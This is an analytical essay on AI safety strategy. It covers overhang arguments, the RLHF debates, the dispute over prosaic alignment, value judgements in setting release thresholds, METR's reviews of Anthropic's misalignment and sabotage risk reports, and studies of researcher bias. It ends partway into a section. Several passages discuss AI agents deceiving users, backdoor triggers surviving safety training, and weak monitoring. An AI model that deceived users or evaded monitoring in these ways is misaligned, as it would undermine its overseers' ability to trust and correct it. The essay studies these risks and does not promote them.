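Many people who worry about advanced AI have justified speeding it up by pointing to overhangs. An overhang is unused capacity, such as spare hardware, that could later produce a sudden jump in AI ability. Suppose the world's chips could support a system with an ability of 100, but the best existing system is at 20 because nobody has tried very hard. If safety-minded researchers hold back, someone else may later make the whole jump within a year. If they push ahead now, ability might rise by 20 a year, giving society four years to adjust.

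Christiano applied this reasoning to RLHF. Ngo quotes him as writing that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, so that progress would be slower at first and more abrupt later. Christiano made similar arguments about spending on training runs and investment in agents built from language models. Ngo also recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help reduce an overhang of computing power.

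The argument works only if the ceiling stays roughly where it is. If progress from 20 to 40 attracts so much investment that the world's chips can soon support 200, the early work has brought advanced AI closer and left a larger gap than before. Ngo thinks this happened. He cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of the growth in US real GDP in the first nine months of 2025. He also complains that safety-minded people used arguments about overhangs to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, each time assuming that some other input would limit progress. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed limit was always something that nobody in AI safety had yet decided to work on.

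Many of the same people now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. Ngo doesn't expect one himself. But if one is possible, a shortage of hardware wouldn't prevent a sudden jump, and using up spare hardware early has only brought that jump closer.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defends much of the work that Ngo attacks, but he conceded in the comments that the arguments about overhangs seem "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Another commenter, who once found them extremely convincing, now doubts that delaying the boom in language models by four years would have made later progress much faster.

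### Why distant consequences invite rationalisation

Ngo explains in general terms how so many thoughtful people accepted weak arguments. Because the future could go in many ways, and the past could have gone in many ways without a particular project, someone who already wants to do the project can focus on the scenarios in which it helps. They may want to do it because they need to feel important, fear wasting their potential, or want money and prestige, which Ngo says were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

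In a reply to commenters, he describes how the chain of reasons grew. MIRI worked directly on what he regards as the hard parts of alignment, as did Christiano before joining OpenAI. At OpenAI, Christiano worked on RLHF to make such research possible later. Amodei built larger models to make research like Christiano's possible. Each step adds an assumption about what other people will do with the results.

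If an argument has three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of holding, the whole argument has about a 34% chance of holding. Raising each estimate to 90% increases that to 73%. None of the three changes looks dishonest, and if a colleague gets one of them reversed, the total is still about 57%. A rule such as "don't build what you think is dangerous" depends on fewer estimates, although people can still argue about what counts as dangerous.

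Ngo thinks the group made the problem worse because its members were reluctant to criticise powerful people or accuse one another of motivated reasoning. As an example, he says that years ago he downvoted a post about the community's failure to criticise AI companies, and he now believes he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He proposes several norms to counter such pressures, including that people should say publicly which beliefs their decisions are based on.

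### How much did human feedback matter?

Christiano has published a defence of his work on RLHF. Besides the overhang argument, he says that RLHF was not very important for ChatGPT, whose effect "would have been very similar if it had been trained via supervised learning", that is, by copying examples of good dialogue instead of learning from people's ratings. If he is right, RLHF researchers bear little responsibility for the boom that followed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, criticised the defence, and Ngo agrees with him that its arguments are suspect.

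Ngo's main evidence is a result OpenAI published about InstructGPT. The company's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. By their judgement, training more than made up for a hundredfold difference in size.

How far this result counts against Christiano depends on how OpenAI had trained the larger model. If that model had only learned to continue text, the result shows that a model needs some training in how to answer, and copying good examples might have worked just as well. If it had already learned from good examples, the result directly tests Christiano's claim and counts against it. Ngo takes the second view, but the sentence he quotes from OpenAI describes the larger model only as "a 175B GPT‑3 model". The researcher Beth Barnes raised a different problem,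 which Ngo calls plausible. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please labellers and then asked labellers to judge it, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement.

Ngo also mentions Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". Sydney is a single product, and it may have differed from ChatGPT in other ways. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, is perhaps stronger evidence, because he had expected RLHF to fail. He changed his mind after Sparrow and said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

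This evidence makes it likely that RLHF improved chatbots a good deal. It doesn't show how much less investors would have put into AI if the first popular chatbot had been somewhat worse, or if another company had released one a year later.

### The missing counterfactual

Several commenters pressed Ngo on that last point. Marks wrote that in Christiano's place he would have made the same choices, and that if those choices made the world worse, he ought to rethink his own career. But he doesn't think Ngo has shown that they made the world worse. He argues that progress in alignment will almost inevitably make AI easier to sell, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. So a critic who shows that alignment work sped up capabilities still has to count the work's benefits.

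Marks thinks these could be large. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful for tasks that nobody can score automatically. He suspects that the decision to build AI from language models had much to do with this. Ngo replied that many things have gone better than expected, but that most of them were luck.

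A commenter named Lukas made a related objection. He said the people Ngo criticises thought speeding up AI was bad, other things being equal, but that other benefits could outweigh the harm. They had never promised to avoid it in every case. To show that they failed by their own standard, Ngo would have to compare the harm with the benefits. Another commenter, Tom, replied that these people had also announced a narrower aim, to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and could have failed at that even if they did good overall.

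Whether they failed at the narrower aim depends on what their results are compared with. Tom accepts that the field's existence has probably helped with this aim. But he thinks it may have helped less than if the same people had kept to alignment and refused to work on capabilities, which was an obvious alternative at the time.

Ngo declines to estimate any of this because he doesn't believe people can reliably evaluate such counterfactuals. He isn't confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world, only that the researchers' reasoning went wrong. That is a claim about bias and needs its own evidence.

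### Bias or a mistaken forecast

A researcher can make an unbiased forecast about hardware and still be wrong, just as a person who honestly puts the chance of rain at 30% and leaves the umbrella at home will get wet three times in ten. Evidence of bias has to concern how people reached the forecast, for example by showing that they dropped a premise when it became inconvenient or ignored the case that counted most against them.

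The boom in chip investment shows only that the overhang forecast was poor. Some of Ngo's other evidence bears more directly on bias:

- Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning. Alignment researchers at all three companies then scaled up language models and trained them with RLHF, which is a form of reinforcement learning. Ngo infers that the safety argument was insincere. But someone could consistently think that a little reinforcement learning on top of a language model is safer than building an agent by reinforcement learning alone.
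- Altman made the overhang argument and later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of hardware. This is a plain contradiction unless he had changed his mind. It concerns an executive with a commercial interest, though, and says little about whether alignment researchers deceived themselves.
- The original version of Christiano's defence of RLHF, according to Ngo, didn't mention ChatGPT at all. That is a striking omission, and Ngo considers the defence well below Christiano's usual standards. Marks read the same arguments and found that they mostly looked solid.
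- Ngo's confession about his vote is direct evidence of motive, but only of his own.

Ngo's choice of cases also matters, because a history of a field based on its publications and products will miss what people decided not to publish. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, gives an example in the comments. In early 2023 his group discussed letting language models reason in a scratchpad, recognised that this would advance capabilities and wrote nothing about it. He adds that people get almost no credit for such restraint. Ngo mentions some restraint, including MIRI's policy of keeping its research private by default, but he associates it with outsiders who had few resources. He originally contrasted them with Amodei, who he said had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size, but he has withdrawn that claim because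 of new evidence.

A commenter pointed out to Ngo that Yudkowsky, whose strategic views were very different from OpenAI's, had praised an RLHF paper. Another commenter added that it was a follow-up paper on summarising text, and that Yudkowsky had mainly liked how its authors foresaw that the method would break down under too much pressure and measured when it did. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence. He said it might move him a bit from thinking the work went wrong predictably towards thinking it was "a reasonable bet at the time". Approval from someone who doesn't share a project's strategy is good evidence here, because a bias towards that strategy can't explain it.

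Readers can ask the same questions about Ngo. He favours agent foundations, and his history largely describes how rival approaches went wrong. Marks thinks that Ngo's standards for good science are idiosyncratic and that he overrates his ability to recognise progress without practical tests. In the same essay, Ngo argues that work on making models "harmless" merged alignment research with ideological control, which is a political judgement. None of this casts doubt on his dates or quotations. His views could most easily affect how he judges other people's sincerity, and his conclusion depends heavily on that judgement.

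### The November 2026 dispute over prosaic alignment

By November 2026 people in the field were arguing about whether anyone should do prosaic alignment research at all. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) describes the two sides. Opponents say that the methods are unlikely to scale to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that companies have to align a model before they can release it, so the research speeds the companies up without making anyone safer. They also argue that it makes a "warning shot" less likely, meaning an accident frightening enough to persuade people to pause AI research. Supporters reply that researchers are learning things that may well help to align superintelligence. At the very least, they say, the methods could make it safe to use models a generation or two ahead of today's, and those models could then speed up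 alignment research.

Each side combines a technical claim about whether the methods scale with a strategic claim about whether people should work on them. Many people who doubt that the methods scale work on them anyway. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives the usual reason for doubt, which is that RLHF relies on human supervision and people won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

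Halberstadt is in the same position. In a second post, *Why I support prosaic alignment* (Halberstadt, 2026), he says he doesn't expect the methods to transfer to a superintelligence that has repeatedly improved itself. But he notes that AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard conjecture, and that developers had aligned that AI using only prosaic methods. A model a few generations later might therefore solve the theoretical problem of alignment, as long as prosaic methods keep it trustworthy enough for people to ask it for a solution and check the answer.

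Checking may be the weak point. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable procedure for verifying that an AI system is aligned, and conceptual alignment work is hard to judge even when people produce it. Halberstadt partly anticipates this, since he wants today's theorists to break alignment down into concrete mathematical questions. The more of the problem they translate into such questions, the better the comparison with the Riemann hypothesis becomes.

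He also rejects the idea that companies would slow down if they couldn't align their models. He thinks releasing models is too profitable, so companies would find superficial fixes that seem to work and then fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations. A commenter, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, asked whether his argument would change if existing prosaic work already consisted of such fixes. Halberstadt answered that his argument would be moot only if better and worse techniques made no difference at all to how models behave, which he considers "blatantly false". Researchers could test whether techniques make a difference by experimenting on models, but no such experiment can settle how companies would react to an unaligned model, because that is a forecast about business and politics.

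In the comments on Ngo's essay, the LessWrong member Raemon argues against commercially useful safety work because companies will eventually have their own reasons to fix the problems everyone can see. On this view, safety researchers who fix those problems early gain nothing lasting and lose years they could have spent on problems the companies ignore. Another commenter replied that early work can still help, because a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it long before it is obvious enough for the world to stop until somebody solves it.

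The argument about jobs is more purely strategic. Halberstadt writes that frontier companies have no shortage of talented applicants, so a person who turns down an alignment job slows nobody down and leaves the job to someone who doesn't care about existential risk. A commenter called RationalElf drew the opposite conclusion, that if an equally good replacement is available, people who do care are free to work elsewhere, for example at the evaluation organisation METR. RationalElf also suspected that such jobs sometimes go unfilled or go to noticeably weaker candidates. Halberstadt answered that the replacement would work on getting the current model released. He added that his advice was for people whose alternative was a job outside AI safety.

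In a footnote, Halberstadt asks whether the same reasoning would justify working on frontier capabilities, and says he has no clear-cut answer. Ngo blames this kind of argument for much of what went wrong. He expects that the ChatGPT team told themselves someone else would build it if they didn't. He says the people most likely to have built it instead were also researchers whose stated motive was alignment, and who were reasoning in the same way.

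People's views of the research also depend on what they expect governments and companies to do. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes Plan A, a global pause, from Plan C, a fallback in case the race continues. Under Plan C, the leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts, and use very advanced models to do alignment research during that time. This makes good alignment teams inside those companies extremely valuable. Under Plan A, public awareness and the technology to verify a treaty matter more. Someone who gives a global pause a 60% chance and someone who gives it 20% can therefore disagree about the value of the same alignment job even if they agree about research methods.

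Alexander opposes what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that safety-minded companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do and that their employees should quit. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts in practice to racing. He argues that people in both cases say that AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, and conclude that they should build it first. Buterin has a point about the period before the pause, since Alexander wants these companies as far ahead as possible. But Plan C also requires the companies to stop and use up their lead, which someone interested only in winning would not do. Neither argument depends on whether RLHF scales.

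Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, approached the question more cooperatively. They privately exchanged statements and revised them until both were ready to publish, and convinced each other on many points along the way. In a comment on Halberstadt's second post, Herd wrote that people can and should work on both alignment and slowing AI down, because each helps in different possible futures. He added that he had seen nobody weigh the benefits and harms at length and conclude that independent alignment research should stop. The worked example supports spreading effort like this if the first few researchers on an agenda achieve more than the hundredth does. But Herd was writing about independent research, and the case for taking a job inside a frontier company also depends on the work doing more to make AI safe than to speed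 the company up.

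## How values set the standard of proof for calling a system safe

After researchers test a system, somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough to call it safe. Tests never make this certain, so the decision depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the same is true whenever a scientist accepts a claim.

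### Rudner's argument

Rudner thought the usual arguments for the role of values in science were weak. They relied on scientists' choice of topics, which defenders of the value-free ideal already allow, and on human prejudices, which those defenders want scientists to keep out. So he looked for a value judgement that even a perfect scientist would have to make.

Rudner wrote that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies one. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how morally serious a mistake would be. People should be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic bomb would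 not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves.

Statisticians make a choice of this kind when they pick a significance level. A scientist who tests at the 5% level accepts that, when there is no real effect, she will still find one about one time in twenty. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. Douglas later based her case against the value-free ideal on the risk of such errors, known as inductive risk.

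### The release threshold

Suppose a company must either release an AI system or withhold it, and let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous system costs L1, withholding a safe one costs L2, and the right decision costs nothing. The expected cost of releasing is p × L1, and the expected cost of withholding is (1 − p) × L2. Releasing is better when

p × L1 < (1 − p) × L2,

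which rearranges to

p < L2 / (L1 + L2).

Now take two people who both put the chance of danger at 5% but disagree about how bad a dangerous release would be.

| | First person: L1 = 99, L2 = 1 | Second person: L1 = 9, L2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the chance of danger | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of releasing | 4.95 | 0.45 |
| Expected cost of withholding | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Better choice | Withhold | Release |

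Neither of them has misread the evidence. They would reach the same verdict only if more evidence moved their estimate below 1% or above 10%.

The limit depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so a person's decision is evidence of how they weigh the two. Someone who would release a system with a 5% chance of being dangerous must think that releasing a dangerous system is less than 19 times as bad as withholding a safe one.

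Strategic views can legitimately change L2. A person who thinks that falling behind a rival country would be a disaster will count withholding a safe system as a large loss. If this raises L2 from 1 to 11 while L1 stays at 99, the limit rises from 1% to 10%, and a system with a 5% chance of danger becomes acceptable. It would be a leak if the same person kept the 1% limit but lowered the estimate from 5% to 0.5% because they wanted the system released. The company releases the system in both cases, and no one can tell from the statement "the system is safe" which of the two happened.

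Companies usually have options besides releasing or withholding a system. Suppose another month of testing means a loss of 0.2 and would show for certain whether the system is dangerous. Both people should then test, since 0.2 is less than the 0.95 that the first expects to lose by withholding and the 0.45 that the second expects to lose by releasing. Existing tests are less reliable than this and so worth less, but people with quite different values can often agree to gather more evidence even when they can't agree on a release.

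### Reporting the probability instead

Scientists might avoid the problem by reporting the 5% and letting other people decide what to do about it, as Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956. He pointed out that people use the same claim for many purposes, and a mistake matters more for some than for others. For example, a vet might accept a lower probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus than a children's doctor would. A scientist who simply "accepts" that the batch is clean has no single measure of how bad a mistake would be. In the release example, an evaluator who reports 5% gives both people what they need without knowing either one's L1 or L2.

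Rudner had already considered this idea in 1953. He answered that a scientist who settles on a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so has still made a value judgement.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because if stating a probability always meant accepting a claim about that probability, that claim would need its own probability, and so on without end. Jeffrey can reply that the 5% expresses how confident the scientist is, and that having some degree of confidence is different from accepting a hypothesis.

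In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, the philosopher Katie Steele agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case is that advisers have to communicate in a set form. If an official scale offers only "low" and "very low", an adviser whose estimate lies near the border has to pick one, and too mild a word may do more harm than too strong a one. She also argues that even if a scientist's private confidence involves no moral choice, announcing it to a government is a public act with consequences.

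Jeffrey's reply therefore succeeds against Rudner's general argument. In practice, it works when evaluators can state a probability and readers can use it, but less well when readers want a verdict or a word such as "safe".

### Judgements inside the study

Jeffrey's argument also works only if the scientist can reach the 5% without making similar value judgements. Douglas argued in 2000 that this often isn't possible. One of her examples is a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions over about twelve years and counted different numbers of cancers, because many of the slides were hard to classify. A pathologist who calls the doubtful slides cancer risks overstating the danger of dioxin, while one who calls them harmless risks understating it, and these errors harm different people.

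AI evaluators face the same difficulty. Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 records of an AI agent's work. In 10 of them the agent plainly deceives its user. In another 40 it gives a false account of what it did, which might be a lie or a mistake. The deception rate is 1% if the evaluator counts only the clear cases and 5% if they include the doubtful ones. Their choice may depend on whether they worry more about missing a dangerous system or about raising a false alarm. A reader who sees only the final rate can't tell which cases the evaluator counted.

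The evaluator could also apply Jeffrey's idea here, by giving each doubtful record a probability of being a lie. If that probability is 30% for each, the expected number of deceptions is 10 + 12 = 22, and the rate is 2.2%. This is manageable for 40 records. But Douglas is right that in practice nobody can attach a probability to all the smaller decisions in a large evaluation. There are hundreds of them, such as which prompts to use, whether to drop a run that crashed and when to stop looking.

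Evaluators have good reason to keep safety margins out of their estimates where they can. Suppose a company will release a system only if its deception rate is below 4%, a limit it set low to be safe. The evaluator's best estimate is 2.2%, but they report 5%, also to be safe. The company then withholds a system that meets its own standard, because it and the evaluator each added a margin for the same risk without telling the other.

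Douglas allows values to determine only how much uncertainty to tolerate in these decisions. The evaluator may therefore count doubtful records as deception because missing a real case would be dangerous, but should do the same for every company's model, including one they hope will win.

Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal against this kind of argument in 2013. He held that scientists can hedge their claims until hardly any risk of error remains. The evaluator can write that the deception rate is between 1% and 5%, depending on how one classifies 40 doubtful records, instead of announcing a rate of 5%. The hedged statement is about as certain as the ordinary facts people rely on every day, so the evaluator doesn't need to weigh the consequences of error before accepting it.

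Hedging an estimate gives readers less information, and whether that matters depends on the highest chance of danger each reader will accept. If an evaluator puts the chance of danger between 2% and 8%, a reader with a 1% limit should withhold the system and one with a 10% limit should release it, so neither needs a more exact figure. A reader with a 5% limit can't decide from that range. A range from 0.01% to 60% would almost certainly be correct, but it would help none of them.

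Betz's method works well for choices that evaluators know they have made and can describe in a sentence, like the 40 records, but less well for choices they made without noticing. Evaluators must also judge which assumptions are worth mentioning, so their values can still influence what they report, though much less than if they had published the 5% alone.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

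Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Their best guess, which is an estimate of p, was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

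They also called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the company withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, runs a test that never raises a false alarm, and finds nothing. If the test catches 95% of dangerous models, the chance of danger falls to about 0.3%. If it catches only half of them, the chance falls to about 2.6%. Many people would call both numbers low, but someone who accepts at most a 1% chance of danger could release the model only after the better test, while someone who accepts up to 10% wouldn't have needed either test.

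So whether evidence is adequate depends on the limit, which can't be derived from METR's estimate or its criticism of the evidence. Confidently ruling out misalignment is a demanding standard, and people can disagree about whether a company has to meet it for a model that is probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. Two people who agree with everything in METR's review may still disagree about whether the evidence is adequate, because one thinks the model's weakness is enough protection and the other wants a second safeguard in case the model is more capable than it seems.

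How long a low risk estimate remains valid also depends on why it is low. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned and, independently, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The chance of both is 0.2%. If the next model is equally likely to be misaligned but has a 30% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the chance of both rises to 6%.

In May, METR (2026) had separated its estimate from its view of the evidence even more explicitly. Anthropic had argued in a February report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this", and wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It objected, for instance, that Anthropic's survey about how people used the model had too small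 a sample, and that the summary of the results had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

It is a good sign when a reviewer rejects an argument but accepts its conclusion, because partisans tend to defend every argument for their side. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion both times, as a reviewer reluctant to contradict the company would also have done. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose this and say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic checked the review. They call the review "relatively lightweight" because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

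### What "low risk" leaves out

In 2025 Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by two of its models "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. "Significant" is as vague here as "negligible", and people call a risk significant when they think somebody should worry about it, so using the word already involves a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

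The August 2026 report divides its argument into smaller claims and rates most of them in words in its headings. It calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, and catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean 5% and 60%. The chance that the misalignment exists and that nobody would prevent the harm is then 5% × 40%, or 2%. A second reader, who takes them to mean 1% and 75%, gets 0.25%. Both figures are upper limits, because a misaligned model might never try to cause a catastrophe. If both readers use these figures and tolerate a risk of at most 1%, the first will want to withhold the model and the second will want to release it, even though they agree with the same two headings.

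The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Without a stated limit, a reader can't tell how much closer this change brings the company to holding a model back.

A company could publish its estimate of the chance of catastrophe alongside the highest chance it would accept. It might estimate the chance at 0.5% and set the limit for release at 1%, because it considers a catastrophe 99 times as bad as withholding a safe model. Many readers would object that a catastrophe is far worse than that. At a ratio of 999,999 to 1, the limit would be one in a million. If the company said only that the risk was "low", readers would have no such figure to dispute, which may be one reason why a company would prefer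 that word.

Publishing a limit would also let outsiders see when a company changes it and check whether the company has kept to it. Published capability thresholds already allow something similar. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could assess this only because Anthropic had set a threshold. The August report also lists changes to the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, so readers can ask why the company changed them. But these thresholds concern what AI models can do, not how large a chance of catastrophe is tolerable.

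Outsiders might well choose a different limit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that scientists outside the companies would suffer from a loss of control over AI like everyone else, but stand to gain much less than company employees from going faster. In the formula, the employees have a larger L2. She expects that, with outsiders involved, the industry would adopt standards that balance safety and speed very differently.

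Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, writes that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She therefore puts disclosure ahead of verification, and wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. This is a fair objection to relying on a published limit alone, because a limit of 1% is little help in judging a system if reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 20%. But the limit would still help researchers choose what to investigate, since the most important evidence is whatever could move the estimate across it.

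Companies also have reasons to keep evidence private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so outside scientists might have read it differently if they had seen it.

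A public limit would make such secrecy a bigger problem. Once a company has promised not to release a model above 1%, anyone inside who wants a release has a reason to argue an estimate of 1.2% down to 0.9%, and outsiders need the evidence to judge that argument.

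## What studies have measured about researchers' views and their findings

An employee who argues a risk estimate down from 1.2% to 0.9% may have noticed something in the evidence or may just want the model released, and no one can tell which from the new number alone. Social scientists face the same problem when judging their colleagues' work, and several groups have tried to measure how far researchers' politics influence their findings. These groups mostly studied economists, sociologists and psychologists, so their results apply to alignment only by analogy.

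### A test for a leak

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, is easiest to use with odds. A person multiplies the odds they gave a claim beforehand by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Two researchers can agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still reach very different conclusions. Suppose one gives odds of 1:9, or 10%, to the claim that safety training will fail to remove deception that arises on its own in future models, and the other gives it odds of 9:1, or 90%. Both read the experiment in which a planted trigger survived safety training, and both judge that result three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first researcher moves to 3:9, or 25%, and the second to 27:1, or 96%, which leaves them 71 percentage points apart.

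So differing conclusions don't prove bias. A better place to look for it is each researcher's estimate of how much likelier the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a supporter of a pause says 20 times likelier, while an opponent says 1.1 times. Starting from even odds, the supporter would end up 95% confident in the claim and the opponent 52%. Each has judged the strength of the evidence in the direction that helps their side, which is a sign that their political commitments are affecting their judgment.

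*Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* distinguishes two habits that would distort how much weight people give to findings. Confirmation bias means accepting evidence they like uncritically, which gives it too much weight, and disconfirmation bias means picking apart evidence they dislike, which gives it too little.

The factor also depends on technical beliefs. Someone with good reasons to think that planted deception behaves like the natural kind may honestly choose a factor of 20. A sharper test keeps the study the same and reverses its result. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two experiments that did this. Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building, which differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students.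 Left-leaning psychologists ranked the manuscript significantly higher when the activists were doing better. Finseraas and colleagues gave Norwegian researchers a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups, and the researchers thought the same design was better when its conclusion had left-liberal implications.

Even this can have an innocent explanation, because a reviewer may take an implausible result as a hint that something went wrong. If a bathroom scale shows that an adult weighs 20 kilograms, for example, the scale is probably broken. This explanation is weaker for the Norwegian reviewers, because they were rating the design, which was the same in both versions.

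### Analytic flexibility

Researchers can also tilt a finding before anyone reviews it through analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose among several defensible ways of running and analysing the same study. If the data are pure noise and a researcher runs ten independent analyses, each at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one is "significant" is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Only about half of those false findings would suit a researcher who hopes for a particular answer, because noise is equally likely to produce a result in either direction. Across ten independent analyses, the chance of getting at least one that suits them is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. A colleague who hopes for the opposite answer has the same chance, so the two could publish contradictory papers from the same noise. Real analyses of one dataset overlap a good deal, so the true chances are lower.

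Researchers can bias their findings without intending to cheat. Borjas and Breznau offer a "benign interpretation" in which researchers have limited time and stop looking once the data give them an appealing result that they can write up. Someone who stops at the first result they like, but keeps going after one they don't, will bias their findings even if they can defend every choice they made.

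Expectations can also affect whether people notice simple mistakes. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, ran an experiment on people applying for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The applicants did a coding task in which a simple error would lead, at random, to either an expected or an unexpected result. They were 20% more likely to catch the error when the result was unexpected.

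Over many errors, a gap of that size skews which ones survive. Suppose a field makes 100 errors that favour what its members expect and 100 that go against it. If they catch 50 of the first kind and 60 of the second, 50 errors that favour their expectations remain, along with 40 that don't. Expecting a result is different from wanting it, but people who believe their own side's claims will usually do both.

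### The immigration experiment

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from many countries and the same hypothesis, that more immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The teams' results ranged from large negative to large positive effects. Breznau and colleagues then coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but these decisions explained less than 5% of the variance in the numerical results. They concluded that the researchers' characteristics didn't explain the rest either.

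Breznau later re-examined that last question with the economist George Borjas. Before the teams saw any data, the organisers had asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used these answers to classify 71 teams: 31 favoured immigration, nine opposed it and 31 were moderate. Together the teams had estimated 1,253 statistical models.

| | Pro-immigration teams | Anti-immigration teams |
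|---|---|---|
| Average estimated effect on support for social programmes | 0.014 | −0.019 |
| Share of estimates significantly positive | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| Share of estimates significantly negative | 2.8% | 11.9% |

The averages differ by only 0.033 and are both close to zero, perhaps partly because every team first reproduced an earlier study that found no effect. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, the difference grew to 0.085 (P = 0.008). A shift of that size would move a team from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates.

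They trace most of the gap to five choices of design:

- whether to combine questions about jobs, health and other programmes into one score;
- whether to measure immigration as the foreign-born share of the population or as net migration per year;
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year have things in common;
- whether to include every available country;
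- whether to add the 2016 survey to the earlier ones.

The teams used 58 combinations of these five choices. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the most negative average results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the most positive. Together, the five choices account for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap, but no single choice mattered much, so a reader who checked them one at a time would have seen nothing odd.

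This is also how Borjas and Breznau explain why the 2022 paper found no link. Its preferred analysis compared teams while holding their design choices constant, which would hide any effect that researchers' views had through those choices.

Other participants had graded each team's design without seeing its results. Moderate teams scored 0.35 on average, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. Borjas and Breznau think strong views may have lowered the quality of the work. But they admit that graders may have preferred conventional designs, and an unconventional design can be closer to the truth.

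### The dispute over four teams

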